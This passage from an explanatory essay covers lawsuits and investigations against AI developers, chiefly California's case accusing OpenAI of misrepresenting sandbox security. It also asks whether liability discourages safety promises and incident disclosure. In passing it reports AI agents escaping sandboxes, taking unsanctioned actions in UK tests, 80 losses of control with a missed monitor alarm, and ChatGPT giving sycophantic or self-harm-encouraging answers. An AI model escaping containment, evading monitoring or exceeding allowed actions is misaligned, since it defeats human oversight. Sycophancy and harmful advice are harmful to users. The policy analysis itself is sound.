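The first part of that reply is true. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But pointing to a shared problem is a weak defense against a claim of deception. If every developer knew that agents might break out of a sandbox, OpenAI had more reason to be careful about what it told the public.

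All of this remains allegation. No court has decided whether OpenAI misled anybody, broke California law or created a nuisance.

### Other cases in progress

In October 2026 a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in courts across the country. They allege that it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. Unlike the Hugging Face case, these suits concern the deployed product, so the states can use ordinary people's conversations as evidence.

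Florida's complaint against OpenAI shows how a tester's work can reach a court. The state Attorney General's Office relies on a law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on the defendants' public statements. To argue that OpenAI's assurances of reliability are false, the office cites an international study by the BBC and NPR, which found errors or misrepresented news in around 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. According to PPC Land, it also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot said "yes" to users about ten times as often as "no". The journalists could not make OpenAI change anything, but Florida's lawyers could put their results before a judge. The findings are imperfect evidence because the 45% covers several companies' chatbots and agreeing with someone is often correct.

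At the federal level, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Outsiders had been asking it to act for some time. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, accused OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices in its complaint *In re OpenAI* (2024), and asked the FTC to investigate and seek an injunction. Such a request can give an agency evidence and a legal argument, but the agency decides whether to use them. In Europe, the AI Office can demand a developer's documents even if no one has complained.

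People who say ChatGPT harmed them have also sued OpenAI. Reuters counts more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

### Whether liability makes developers promise less

A deception claim must be based on a statement. If OpenAI had never described its sandboxes as secure, California would have had only its nuisance claim and any claims that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or unlawful. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to replace "we monitor every agent" with "we take monitoring seriously". Chan's worry that pressure to show adherence will produce vaguer specs is stronger here, because losing a lawsuit costs a company money, whereas a bad score embarrasses it.

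Some private lawsuits could add to the pressure. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in San Francisco, the plaintiff's claims include "negligent undertaking", which rests on the principle that someone who volunteers to protect other people must do it with reasonable care. Such claims might lead a developer to conclude that it is safer not to volunteer protections.

Keeping quiet only partly protects a company. Lines also claims that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users, and neither claim requires a broken promise. Warnings are public statements about safety, so a company that says less to avoid claims about broken promises can expose itself to claims that it failed to warn users. State laws also now require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a hospital or bank choosing a supplier will want written assurances.

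Liability may discourage developers from disclosing incidents more than it discourages them from making promises. OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80 losses of control and the account of the missed alarm in June. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". California sued it two months later. Another developer might respond by investigating less thoroughly or writing less down.

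Developers already had reasons to keep quiet about failures. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Courts and regulators could impose smaller penalties for failures that a company reports promptly and larger ones for those that outsiders find first. California's accusation of stonewalling is consistent with this approach, because it treats withholding information as a wrong in itself. Exempting companies from liability for anything they disclose would go too far, since a developer could then excuse any failure by publishing a report about it.

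Liability could also lead developers to make more precise promises. People can disagree about what "strict" means in a promise of "strict control". OpenAI's new rule that monitors must cover every tool-using evaluation of a model at Sol's level or above is much easier to check, and an honest company could use its logs to prove it had complied. More precise promises would help testers, provided developers did not stop making promises about subjects where precision is hard.
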